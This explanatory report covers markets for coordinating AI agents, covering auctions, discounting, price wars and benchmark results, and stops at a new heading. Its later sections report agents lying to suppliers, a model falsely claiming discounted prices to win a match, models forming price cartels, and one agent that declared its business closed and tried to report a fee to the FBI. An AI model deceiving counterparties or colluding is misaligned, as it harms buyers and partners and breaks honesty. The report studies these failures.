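# The limits of markets for coordinating AI agents: short-termism, externalities and hidden dependence on shared infrastructure

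## How markets coordinate AI agents, and what they need to work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions such as calling software tools, trading or sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. For example, a system that compares fares, books a seat and rebooks after a cancellation is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists flights is not. Firms increasingly run agents in groups, so they need a way to allocate jobs and scarce resources, such as computing time, among them.

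In most multi-agent systems today, a central program called an orchestrator splits up the task and assigns the parts. Market-based coordination replaces the orchestrator with prices, auctions or contracts. Several researchers now propose it for large populations of agents that belong to different owners. Such markets can go wrong even when every agent does what its principal asked. They can favour near-term gains over larger later ones, leave out costs that fall on third parties, and come to depend on shared infrastructure without anyone pricing in the risk that it fails.

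### One job, from posting to payment

Suppose a company wants a bug fixed in its software. Its buyer agent posts a description of the job, a test that a correct fix must pass and the most it will pay. Seller agents bid, and the buyer agent awards the job. This sequence follows the Contract Net Protocol, a bidding procedure from early distributed computing. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that the standards body FIPA later adopted the protocol.

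A seller has to decide what to bid. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, a test of AI models as bidders, use a break-even formula. If the job will cost the agent *c* in computing, if it succeeds with probability *p*, and if it owes a penalty *k* for failing, then the lowest price worth accepting, payable only on success, is

*b* = (*c* + *k*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

Suppose an agent is paid only if it completes a task and owes a $2 penalty if it fails. Agent A expects to spend $0.10 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so its break-even bid is about $0.63. Agent B spends $0.40 but succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so it can bid about $0.53. B wins despite its higher computing costs because it is more reliable. In a second-price auction, B then receives A's bid of $0.63 if it succeeds. This rule gives sellers a reason to bid honestly, because padding a bid cannot raise the payment and may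 lose the job.

B delivers the fix, and the buyer agent runs the test and pays. One way to pay is x402, a protocol that makes payment part of a web request. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) describes how the seller's server answers a request with the code 402 ("Payment Required") and a price, and the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed authorisation. An intermediary called the facilitator checks the authorisation and settles the payment on a blockchain. No human has to approve the payment. A contract that pays only for a working fix also needs someone to hold the money until the test passes.

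### The case for markets

The argument for leaving such decisions to prices goes back to Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) held that the knowledge an economy runs on is always spread among many people. One person knows of an idle machine, another of a half-empty ship. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, its users economise, and the makers of substitutes adjust, though hardly any of the users know why the price rose. A planner would first have to collect all this local knowledge, and Hayek thought that much of it could not be recorded in statistics.

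Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, applied the argument to software. They proposed "agoric" systems, from the Greek *agora* (marketplace), in which programs own processor time and memory and charge one another for their use. A program deciding whether to store a result or recompute it at every request compares the storage rent with the cost of recomputing multiplied by the rate of requests. When memory is scarce, its rent rises, and programs discard their least valuable stored results without any system-wide rule. Miller and Drexler still expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", because very small transactions cannot cover the cost of accounting and haggling.

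How large those islands should be depends on what it costs to trade. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is expensive, because somebody must find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, observes that AI agents may come to do this work at very low cost, which would change what firms do themselves and what they buy. Cheap agents would also make some market designs practical for the first time, such as matching systems that need every participant to rank every option, a tedious task for people that software can do easily. The chapter leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

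*MarketBench* illustrates the possible gain with a small model. Suppose a principal values a finished task at $10. A cheap agent costs $1 and can do half of all tasks; a better one costs $3 and can do 80 per cent, independently of which tasks the cheap agent can do. After costs, the principal earns an average of $5 a task by always hiring the better agent and $4 by always hiring the cheap one. Hiring both at once also earns $5, because the principal often pays twice for the same result. If each agent can tell correctly before it bids whether it can do a particular task, the cheap agent takes the tasks it can do, the better one takes those it can do from the remainder, and neither attempts tasks that both would fail. The average then rises to $7.30, entirely because the agents have information that the principal lacks.

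Markets may also solve the problem of crediting each contributor to a long task, which is difficult under an orchestrator. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, have agents built on large language models buy a half-finished task, work on it and auction it to the next agent. An agent's profit is its resale price minus its purchase price and computing cost; the last agent collects the customer's reward. If the customer pays $1 for a checked report and checking costs $0.10, the draft is worth up to $0.90 to the checker. If the checker pays $0.80 for the draft and writing it costs $0.30, the research notes are worth up to $0.50 to the writer, while useless notes attract no bids. Resale prices therefore divide the reward among the contributors without a supervisor having to judge what each one deserves. Gemp and colleagues report higher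 success rates than centralised orchestration in trials that included a mathematics task and a synthetic news market.

### What the theory requires

Under the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put in its modern form in the 1950s, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The theorem assumes that every effect a trade has on anyone is priced. It also assumes that markets exist today for goods to be delivered later, including goods whose delivery depends on an uncertain event, and that no participant is large enough to set prices alone. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still divide the gains very unequally.

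Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, take this theorem as their benchmark. Agents that search and compare tirelessly bring real markets closer to the frictionless ones in the theory. But an agent may misjudge what its principal wants, since nobody can spell out every preference in advance. If prices are held fixed, the principal ends up with the wrong goods. Agents' mistakes can also distort prices. In large markets, prices still reflect what people want if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but not if many agents share a bias towards one marketplace. Hadfield and Koh also stress how much ordinary markets depend on law. Contracts require parties whom a court can identify, and AI agents still lack the registration and records that would make this possible. Overall, they argue that theory does not settle how an economy of agents will turn out, and that much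 depends on the institutions people build for it.

Bidders also have to estimate their own abilities accurately. Suppose agent A has a true success rate of 80 per cent but estimates it at 95. It now bids $0.21, beats the more reliable B, and loses about eight cents on the average job, and the buyer is less likely to get a working fix. Fradkin and Krishnan found similar errors in all six models they tested on 93 software tasks. The models solved between 75 and 81 per cent of the tasks, but their average predictions ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most overconfident, predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) and used nearly 56,000. In simulated auctions, where each model bid alone against a random reserve price, Gemini won 85 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5 per cent, although both had solved the same share of tasks.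 Giving the models a summary of their past results improved their forecasts but hardly changed their profits. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate their abilities more accurately.

When buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, the bad sellers can drive out the good, a problem economists call adverse selection. To address this, *Markets and Computation* proposes that sellers post a cash bond against poor work and that buyers rely on good reputations instead of lists of bad actors, since a program can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name.

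### Where the failures enter

How strongly an agent favors the near term depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that converts a payoff one period away into its value now. With a factor of 0.9, $100 ten periods away is worth about $35 today; with 0.5, it is worth about ten cents. A market can still work when its agents are short-sighted. The agents in the resale chain look no further than their next transaction, but the chain can still serve the customer's final purpose because every buyer pays for what later buyers will want. This mechanism depends on resale. If nobody will pay today for the benefit that careful maintenance brings in three years, the agent doing the maintenance isn't paid for that benefit, and the theorem's requirement of markets for future goods isn't met.

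Costs to third parties break the requirement that every effect has a price. An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone outside it and that the price does not reflect. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. An agent can write a tailored letter for almost nothing, so every applicant gains by sending more of them, and employers spend more time screening. The employers' attention behaves like a common-pool resource, which many people can use but each use depletes. A public good poses the opposite problem. A shared list of fraudulent sellers would help even agents that had not contributed to it, and one agent's use would not diminish it, so each agent has reason to leave the work to others. The affected parties can sometimes bargain over a harm. Otherwise the textbook answer is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that one more unit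 of an activity does to others. Shahidi and colleagues see that logic in "pay-per-crawl", a feature from the network company Cloudflare that lets websites charge agents for visits.

Miller and Drexler were more hopeful on this point. They wrote that computation need not produce pollution or other effects on objects that have not consented. That is plausible for programs sealed off from one another in a system where every resource has an owner, but much less plausible for agents that crawl websites and write to strangers. Their paper also contains a counterexample. An ordinary scheduler gives each process an equal turn on the processor, so a program can take a larger share by spawning copies of itself, and the processor becomes an overused commons.

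The requirement that no participant can set prices applies to buyers as well as sellers. The familiar violation is collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level by agreement or by learning not to undercut each other. In the resale chain of Gemp and colleagues, one step had only one eligible buyer, which bid the minimum and left the agents upstream unable to cover their costs. Perfect competition would also cause a problem in the chain, because exact copies of every agent would bid profits down to nothing and leave owners no reason to take part. The chain worked when rivals were similar but not identical.

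Shared infrastructure adds a risk that ordinary prices do not reflect. A shared dependency is a component, such as a cloud region, a model or a software package, that many agents rely on at once. Each principal may have good reasons for choosing it, and the fee covers the service on a normal day. The theorem also requires a contract that pays out if the component goes down and takes its users with it. Without such contracts, an agent that joins the most popular provider pays nothing for making a joint breakdown larger. Such a breakdown would be a correlated failure, in which many agents fail together from one cause. Hadfield and Koh point to copying as a further cause, because copies of one agent make the same mistakes, which do not cancel out. Systemic risk is the danger that a failure spreads or strikes widely enough to disable a whole market. Designers can guard against it with circuit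 breakers, automatic rules that slow or halt activity past a danger threshold. They can also keep agents in a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets more or less separate from the human economy, and limit its permeability, the extent to which events on one side affect the other.

### How much agents trade today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a small market of this kind with real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system without human intervention. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees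 later exchanged the actual goods according to the results of one all-Opus run, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the parallel runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Participants did not notice the disadvantage of having the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair. This matters for adverse selection, because people who cannot tell that their agent is weak have no reason to replace it. Anthropic calls the project a pilot with self-selected volunteers and says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the results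 are limited evidence of how agents behave when businesses try to exploit them.

Hodge, writing for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs in September 2026, counted 198.9 million payments on x402, an open payment network, since May 2025. They totalled $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each. He then excluded addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten customers, which cut the total by roughly half, to $25.6 million. He attributes between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that to agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, and the rest looks like the work of ordinary scripts. The range may be too low, because he treats varied payments as a sign of an agent, so an agent that repeatedly buys one service would count as a script. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted x402 total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions.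 A newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, settled about $25,000 in the first weeks after its launch in March 2026.

Growth has been uneven. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, adjusted x402 volume had fallen 77 per cent by May 2026 from its peak of $5.15 million in November 2025. Cryptopolitan (2026) reported 8.7 million transfers in the week of August 17, 2026, the most of any week that year, but they were worth only $367,950. The trade is concentrated. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of the value moved in one digital dollar, USDC, and in the record week of November 2025 a single blockchain, Base, carried about 93 per cent of the transfers. If either had failed, most of this trade would have stopped at once.

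## Why competing agents favour the near term

A buyer on x402 usually gets what it paid for at once, but much valuable work takes longer to produce its benefits. An agent that rewrites a fragile program today may save its owner years of repairs, and one that treats a supplier fairly may get better terms next season. Whether an agent does such work depends on how much it values later gains relative to immediate ones, and on whether it expects to still be around to receive them.

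### When it pays to wait

Economists often express impatience as a yearly discount rate, *r*. The discount factor is then 1/(1 + *r*), so a rate of 3 per cent gives a factor of about 0.97 and a rate of 10 per cent gives about 0.91.

Suppose an owner has timber worth $100 that grows 5 per cent a year. The owner can sell it now or wait a year and get $105. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, waiting is worth 105/1.03, or $101.90 today, so the owner waits. At 10 per cent, waiting is worth only $95.50, so the owner sells at once. Under this harvest-or-wait rule, an owner leaves a resource to grow only if its growth rate exceeds the discount rate. The same rule applies to maintenance. Spending $100 on a program now to avoid $105 of repairs next year is worthwhile at 3 per cent but not at 10.

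The mathematician Colin Clark applied this reasoning to animal populations in two 1973 papers, *The Economics of Overexploitation* and *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species*. Overfishing is often explained by open access, because any fish that one boat leaves behind may go to a rival. Clark showed that a sole owner can also find it profitable to wipe out a population. This can happen if the discount rate is far enough above the fastest rate at which the animals can multiply and catching the last of them is still profitable.

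Populations grow more slowly as they fill their habitat, so the most profitable choice is often to harvest part of the stock. In a standard model, the growth rate falls in a straight line from *g*, when the stock is very small, to zero at the habitat's capacity, *K*. If fishing costs nothing and the price stays constant, the owner keeps a stock of

*x* = (*K*/2)(1 − *r*/*g*)

If the capacity is 1,000 tonnes and *g* is 20 per cent, an owner with a discount rate of 3 per cent keeps 425 tonnes and an owner with a rate of 10 per cent keeps 250. An owner with a rate of 20 per cent or more keeps nothing. In practice, the last fish may survive because scarce fish are hard to find and so cost more to catch. Many digital resources lack this protection. An agent can send its millionth message as easily as its first, even if hardly anyone still reads its messages.

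The risk of losing the resource has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the owner of the timber discounts at 3 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the forest. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 101.9, or 96.8, so even this patient owner cuts the trees down.

### When it pays to cooperate

A similar calculation applies to honesty between trading partners. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets the reward *R* if both cooperate and the punishment payoff *P* if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets the temptation payoff *T* and its partner gets *S*, the lowest payoff. In a single round, an agent gets a higher payoff by cheating than by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

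If the agents expect to meet again, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then refuse to cooperate ever after. With a discount factor *δ*, lasting cooperation is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 meets it, since cooperation is worth 60 and cheating 24. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two agents that each expect the other to cheat will both keep cheating. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when sellers use the same threat to keep prices high.

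If the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced each period, its effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, because it may not be there to receive the next payoff. Cooperation is now worth about 5.7 and cheating about 5.9, so the agent cheats even though its owner is as patient as before. When the punishment is mild, a smaller risk has the same effect. If *P* is 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.8, and a 16 per cent risk of replacement each period is enough to break cooperation.

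This result assumes that the agent counts only the payoffs it receives before it is replaced. If its successor takes over the same account and trading partners, and the owner has told the agent to value the successor's profits too, the discount factor stays at 0.95. So frequent replacement makes agents short-sighted only under some instructions.

### Pressure from the market

A business that runs out of cash can't benefit from its long-term plans. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The run ends early if the model fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppose the machine is empty and the agent has $20 left. One supplier is cheap but takes two weeks to deliver, and another charges more but delivers in three days. The cheap supplier offers more profit on each can,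 but an agent that spends its last $20 there will go bankrupt before the cans arrive.

The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) varied the financial pressure on GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. The model sold far fewer items when it started with $100 instead of $500. With a daily fee of $5, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not raise sales, because the model got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Financial pressure can cut a plan short, but an agent also needs to have a plan. Each setting had only five runs.

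Real businesses face the same problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with business ideas and try to profit from them in the real world. In an early snapshot, each of the 15 businesses listed had lost between $18 and $503 and had made at most four sales. New businesses often lose money at first, so it was too early to judge them. But an owner who closed every loss-making business then would have closed all 15, including any that might have succeeded.

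Owners also have good reason to replace an agent when a better or cheaper one arrives. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 averaged $3,887 over the simulated year, and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. GPT-6 Sol reached 93 per cent of the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model, for about an eighth of the computing cost. An agent that counts only its own earnings therefore has little reason to build a relationship that will mainly benefit its successor.

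### Instructions from the principal

A principal can also shorten an agent's horizon by what it chooses to measure. The instructions in *Vending-Bench 2* make the bank balance at the end of the year the only measure of success, so unsold stock counts for nothing. Suppose that, ten days before the end, the agent can place a $200 order that would sell for $350 at an even pace over thirty days. The order would bring in about $117 by the last day, lowering the score by $83. In the original test, Backlund and Petersson valued unsold stock at its purchase price, so the same order would raise the score by $50. A company that planned to stay in business would want the order. Neither rule puts any value on the goodwill of customers and suppliers after the final day.

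Payment by the task has a similar effect. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) model an agent that maximises its discounted profit over many jobs. The agent can spend computing power on its current jobs or on internal actions, such as testing its own abilities or learning a better method. Internal actions cost money now and raise profit only in later jobs. An agent with many jobs ahead may even take a badly paid one for the experience, while an agent hired for a single task has no reason to. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many AI providers charge by the token, which gives an agent a reason to write longer answers than the client needs. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test how strongly agents respond to these incentives.

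A principal that looks mainly at computing costs may also choose a poor long-term manager. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models each run 20 simulated vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days. The computing bill for GPT-6.1 Sol was about 80 times that for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while its assets grew only 2.9 times as much, so DeepSeek achieved far more growth per dollar of computing. But the reported averages imply bills of roughly $240 and $3 for the whole period, and GPT-6.1 Sol finished with about 175,000 yuan more than DeepSeek, so the extra computing was well worth buying for an owner who waited the full 180 days.

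### Limits of the model

Some short-sightedness may come from the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that led to a high score. If each attempt lasts minutes or hours, the score leaves out anything that would happen weeks later, so the model gets no practice preparing for it. This could plausibly weaken long-term planning, but the vending tests can't isolate the effect of training because they compare finished models.

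Limited memory may also lead agents to favour the near term. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it needs notes to keep track of months of work. In the original *Vending-Bench*, the agent saw the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and could store notes elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Yet every model failed badly in some runs, and Sonnet sold nothing in one of its five.

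The failures usually began when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. Checking the stock again later that day would have solved the problem, but the agent treated the failed attempt as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

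Backlund and Petersson found little sign that full memory caused these failures. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its memory filled up. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

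The best models of 2026 have largely overcome this kind of collapse. Andon Labs reports that top performers in *Vending-Bench 2* keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 from a $500 start. There is still room for better planning. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times as much, though this figure does not come from a human trial.

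*AutoVend* shows that progress has been uneven. Shi and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that set stock targets from the past 30 days of sales and restocked weekly. The program turned 40,000 yuan into about 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and finished with more than the program in all three of its runs. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 and finished with less than the program in all twelve of their runs.

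Some of the mistakes came from reacting to each day's events without a longer plan. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to revisit a campus machine after a single day and add four items, although the machine had earned only about 5 yuan since the previous visit. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in a late month than in an early one. Shi and colleagues do not conclude that the models failed to learn, because outside conditions and stock levels had also changed. They ran each model only three times, in one simulated world.

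Poor planning is different from impatience. An agent that repeats an impossible order may still value future profit as highly as its owner does. A contract that rewards later results can help when an able agent has short-sighted incentives, but it can't give a weak model the ability to plan.

### When markets reward patience

Markets can also reward patience, for example through asset prices. To the owner who discounts at 10 per cent, waiting is worth 95.5, but a buyer who discounts at 3 per cent would pay up to 101.9 for the growing timber. The owner does better by selling to this buyer, who lets the trees grow, than by cutting them down for 100. One patient buyer is enough to protect the forest, as long as the owner can transfer it and the buyer can check its condition. The trees are still cut down if even the most patient buyer's discount rate exceeds their growth rate.

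Asset prices can reward agents for long-term work when the result outlives the agent and a buyer can inspect it. A data set, a website or a working program may qualify. Quality that a buyer can't see is harder to reward. If carefully and carelessly maintained assets look the same at the time of sale, they sell for the same price, and an agent that plans to sell has no reason to take care.

Reputation can reward quality that becomes visible only later. Zhang and colleagues define an agent's reputation as what clients believe about its quality after seeing its past results, reviews and test scores. Clients pay more for an agent with a good reputation, so cheating reduces its future income. Suppose a good reputation adds $1 to an agent's earnings in every future period. With a discount factor of 0.95, that reputation is worth $19 today, and the agent won't risk it for a one-time gain of $5.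 With a factor of 0.475, it is worth only about 90 cents, and the agent takes the $5. An agent that expects to lose its place soon discounts future earnings heavily, so reputation does little to restrain it unless the agent also counts what its owner would lose.

Reputation cannot deter cheating if an agent can change its name for free and clients trust newcomers at once. An agent that cheats can then return to cooperation under a new name, so its later payoff is *R* instead of *P*. The threshold becomes (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *R*) = 1, which no discount factor below 1 can reach. Clients can respond by paying newcomers less until they have built a record, or by asking for the cash bond that Miller and Drexler proposed. Both measures make changing names costly, but they also make entry harder for honest newcomers.

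Copying an agent can make reputation a stronger or weaker deterrent to cheating. If a thousand copies work under one name, and each earns an extra $1 a period because of that name, their shared reputation is worth $19,000 to a patient owner. The owner has a strong reason to prevent any copy from cheating for $5. If every copy has its own disposable name, the owner risks very little when one cheats.

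An owner can also put a different model behind an established name. Andon Labs found that behaviour varied widely between related models. In its tests, it never saw GPT-6 Astra lie, but GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it. A good record from one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a useful reputation system would have to track which version did each job.

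Clients also have to find out about bad conduct before it can damage a reputation. In one run, Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the new supplier matched them. The false claim brought an immediate gain because the new supplier could not check it. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so high profits did not depend on deception. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agent markets combine reputation systems with auditing, which would make false claims easier to catch. They treat this as one of several layers of protection because they expect no single measure to be enough.

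Long contracts reward patience more directly. A client can hold back part of the fee and pay it only if the work still holds up later. Suppose a shortcut saves an agent $5 now and causes a failure in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the client must hold back at least $5.26 to make the shortcut unprofitable. If the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced and would then lose the payment, the sum doubles to $10.53. It returns to $5.26 if the agent works for its owner's profit and the client pays the owner even after the agent has been replaced. However, a client that commits to one agent for three years can't switch when a better or cheaper one appears.

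An owner that switches off an agent keeps its assets, reputation and contracts. These can encourage patient behaviour if the owner expects to stay in business and instructs its agents to count the owner's later gains and losses. They do much less to encourage patience if the owner can also disappear. For example, someone who trades through a new blockchain address can take a payment and abandon the address, leaving the other party with no one to hold to the contract.

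## Price wars, crashes and collusion among trading agents

Agents with patient owners still depend on prices. Even an agent that plans well can produce a bad result if sellers undercut one another until they go bankrupt, or keep prices high at the buyers' expense. Agents may also trade too clumsily to reach a sensible price, even in a market designed to produce one.

### Do agents find the competitive price?

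In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and two traders make a deal when a bid meets an asking price. Most large stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people who knew only their own price limits came close to the competitive price within a few rounds. Struski, Swistak and colleagues gave language models the same task in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026).

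Eleven buyer agents had spending limits from $0.75 to $3.25, in 25-cent steps, and eleven seller agents had costs over the same range. At $2.00, six buyers can afford to buy and six sellers can sell without a loss, so the competitive outcome is six trades at about that price. The buyer with the $3.25 limit then gains $1.25, and all the traders together gain $7.50. In each of five rounds, the program picked agents at random, up to 300 times, and each could post an offer that improved on the standing one. There were ten runs for each of three models, and all 22 agents in a run used the same model.

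None of the models matched Smith's human traders, though GPT-5.4 mini came closest. Its average price fell from $2.33 in the first round to $2.13 in the last, when it captured 91 per cent of the possible gain. But its prices were still typically 11.7 per cent away from the competitive price, compared with 3.5 per cent for Smith's traders. The larger GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than four trades in every round, and in its worst round it captured $2.70 of the possible $7.50, or 36 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse in its last round than in its first.

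The agents lost much of this money by improving offers a cent at a time instead of trading. Suppose the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.20. A buyer with a limit of $3.00 could accept the ask and gain 80 cents. Most agents instead improved the standing offer by one cent, which could earn them a larger profit but risked ending the round without a trade. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the bid and ask had almost met. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that it might have completed more trades with more turns, but point out that a slow market wastes gains on the way to equilibrium. Their human benchmark is a single session, so the exact difference between agents and humans is uncertain.

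### How a price war works

Sellers can also damage a market by reacting to each other too readily. In the late 1990s, IBM researchers began studying programs that reset prices automatically, which Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, called pricebots. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated five pricebots selling an identical product that cost nothing to make. A quarter of the buyers looked at one price, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five. The maximum prices buyers would pay were spread evenly between nothing and, say, $1.

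Suppose there are 100 buyers and every seller charges 50 cents, the price a cartel would choose. Each seller attracts 20 buyers, half of whom are willing to pay, and earns $5. If one seller cuts its price to 49 cents, it attracts all 50 buyers who compare every price, 10 of those who compare two, and 5 of those who look at only one. About 33 of these 65 buyers are willing to pay, so the seller earns about $16. A rival can then earn more by charging 48 cents, and sellers keep undercutting each other in this way.

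At about 2 cents, the cheapest seller earns only $1.25, the same as a seller who returns to 50 cents and sells only to buyers who don't compare prices. Below that point, raising the price is more profitable than another cut, so sellers go back to 50 cents and the undercutting starts again. Kephart and colleagues found that sellers in this cycle still earned about two-thirds of what a cartel would have earned, because prices were well above the bottom much of the time.

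These sellers were short-sighted, each choosing the price that would earn the most until a rival changed its own. Foresight shortened the price wars when the researchers replaced one of two sellers in a market with a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error how much present and future profit each price will bring. The program undercut its rival as usual until the rival's price fell below about 20 cents. It then dropped straight to about 4 cents, which made it worthwhile for the rival to return to 50 cents. Skipping the gradual undercutting at low prices raised both sellers' profits by more than 20 per cent.

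When both sellers used Q-learning, prices never fell below 44 cents, and the sellers together earned 97 per cent of what a cartel would have earned. *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998) had already reported other experiments in which even the smallest amount of lookahead could greatly reduce or end price wars. This helped the sellers but deprived buyers of low prices.

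Kephart thought software agents might have price wars more often than people do, because software buyers are less attached to familiar sellers and programs can change prices cheaply. His group also found that when all sellers followed the short-sighted rule, the one that changed its price most often earned the most, so each seller has a reason to change prices faster than the others.

### The Crash in *Agent Bazaar*

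The pricebots had no costs, so they could not go bankrupt. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) adds costs in a simulation called The Crash. Five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500, buys stock at $1 a unit and pays daily overhead of $2 plus 5 per cent of the cash it holds. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at a random sample of the firms and buy from the cheapest one they see. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market for good.

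If the firms share the customers equally, each sells six units a day, and the overhead adds 33 cents to the cost of each unit. A firm then breaks even at about $1.33 a unit, not counting the charge on cash. Any firm can attract more customers by charging slightly less than the others, and if they all keep undercutting each other, the price falls below cost.

Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times, for a total of 15 firms per model in each setting. When customers compared three firms and no firm had special instructions, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 10 of the 15 run by GPT 5.4. The surviving firms then raised their prices, to a final average of $3.42 for Gemini and $3.69 for GPT. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their average price was $1.94. The rules were the same for all three models, so the difference came from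 how each model set prices and bought stock.

The charge on cash probably makes the simulation harsher than most real markets. Without it, a firm that sells at exactly $1 would lose only its overhead, and its $500 would last 250 days. With the charge, the money runs out after about 51 days. A firm that saves for a price war therefore loses most of its savings before it can use them.

Comparison shopping made bankruptcies more common. A firm could not win a rival's customers by cutting its price unless those customers saw more than one firm. In markets where they saw all five, the cheapest firm could take every sale, and more than 65 per cent of firms failed with every model, even when all five were told not to sell at a loss. Selling below cost may not explain all of these failures. If one firm charges $1.99 and the others charge $2.00, every customer goes to the first firm until it runs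 out of stock, and the others make no sales but still pay their overhead.

Karten and colleagues tried two remedies. One was the "stabilising firm", an agent told to keep its price above its full cost, ignore rivals' price cuts and buy only the stock it expected to sell. It also reviewed its own best past days before each decision. When each customer saw only one firm, three stabilising firms out of five were enough to keep bankruptcies to three in 15 for Gemini and two in 15 for the other two models. When each customer compared three firms, Gemini needed all five to be stabilising firms before its bankruptcies fell to one in 15. With only three stabilising firms, the bankruptcy rate was above 0.80 for both Gemini and GPT 5.4. GPT 5.4's rate had been 0.67 with no stabilising firms. With so few runs, that rise could be chance, but three stabilising firms were clearly not enough to prevent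 GPT 5.4's bankruptcies.

The other remedy was to use reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on simulated markets, rewarding it for keeping them healthy. As its results improved, the training program gave it fewer stabilising partners. The average price settled near $2.00. Survival among competing firms without stabilising instructions rose from zero to 68 per cent, so the trained firms protected their rivals as well as themselves. On a combined score that also covered the fraud market, the small model reached 0.79, against 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. However, each training market lasted only 32 days. The opponents were also fixed copies of the original model, so the results do not show how the trained firms would do against rivals that learn to exploit them.

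### When agents keep prices high

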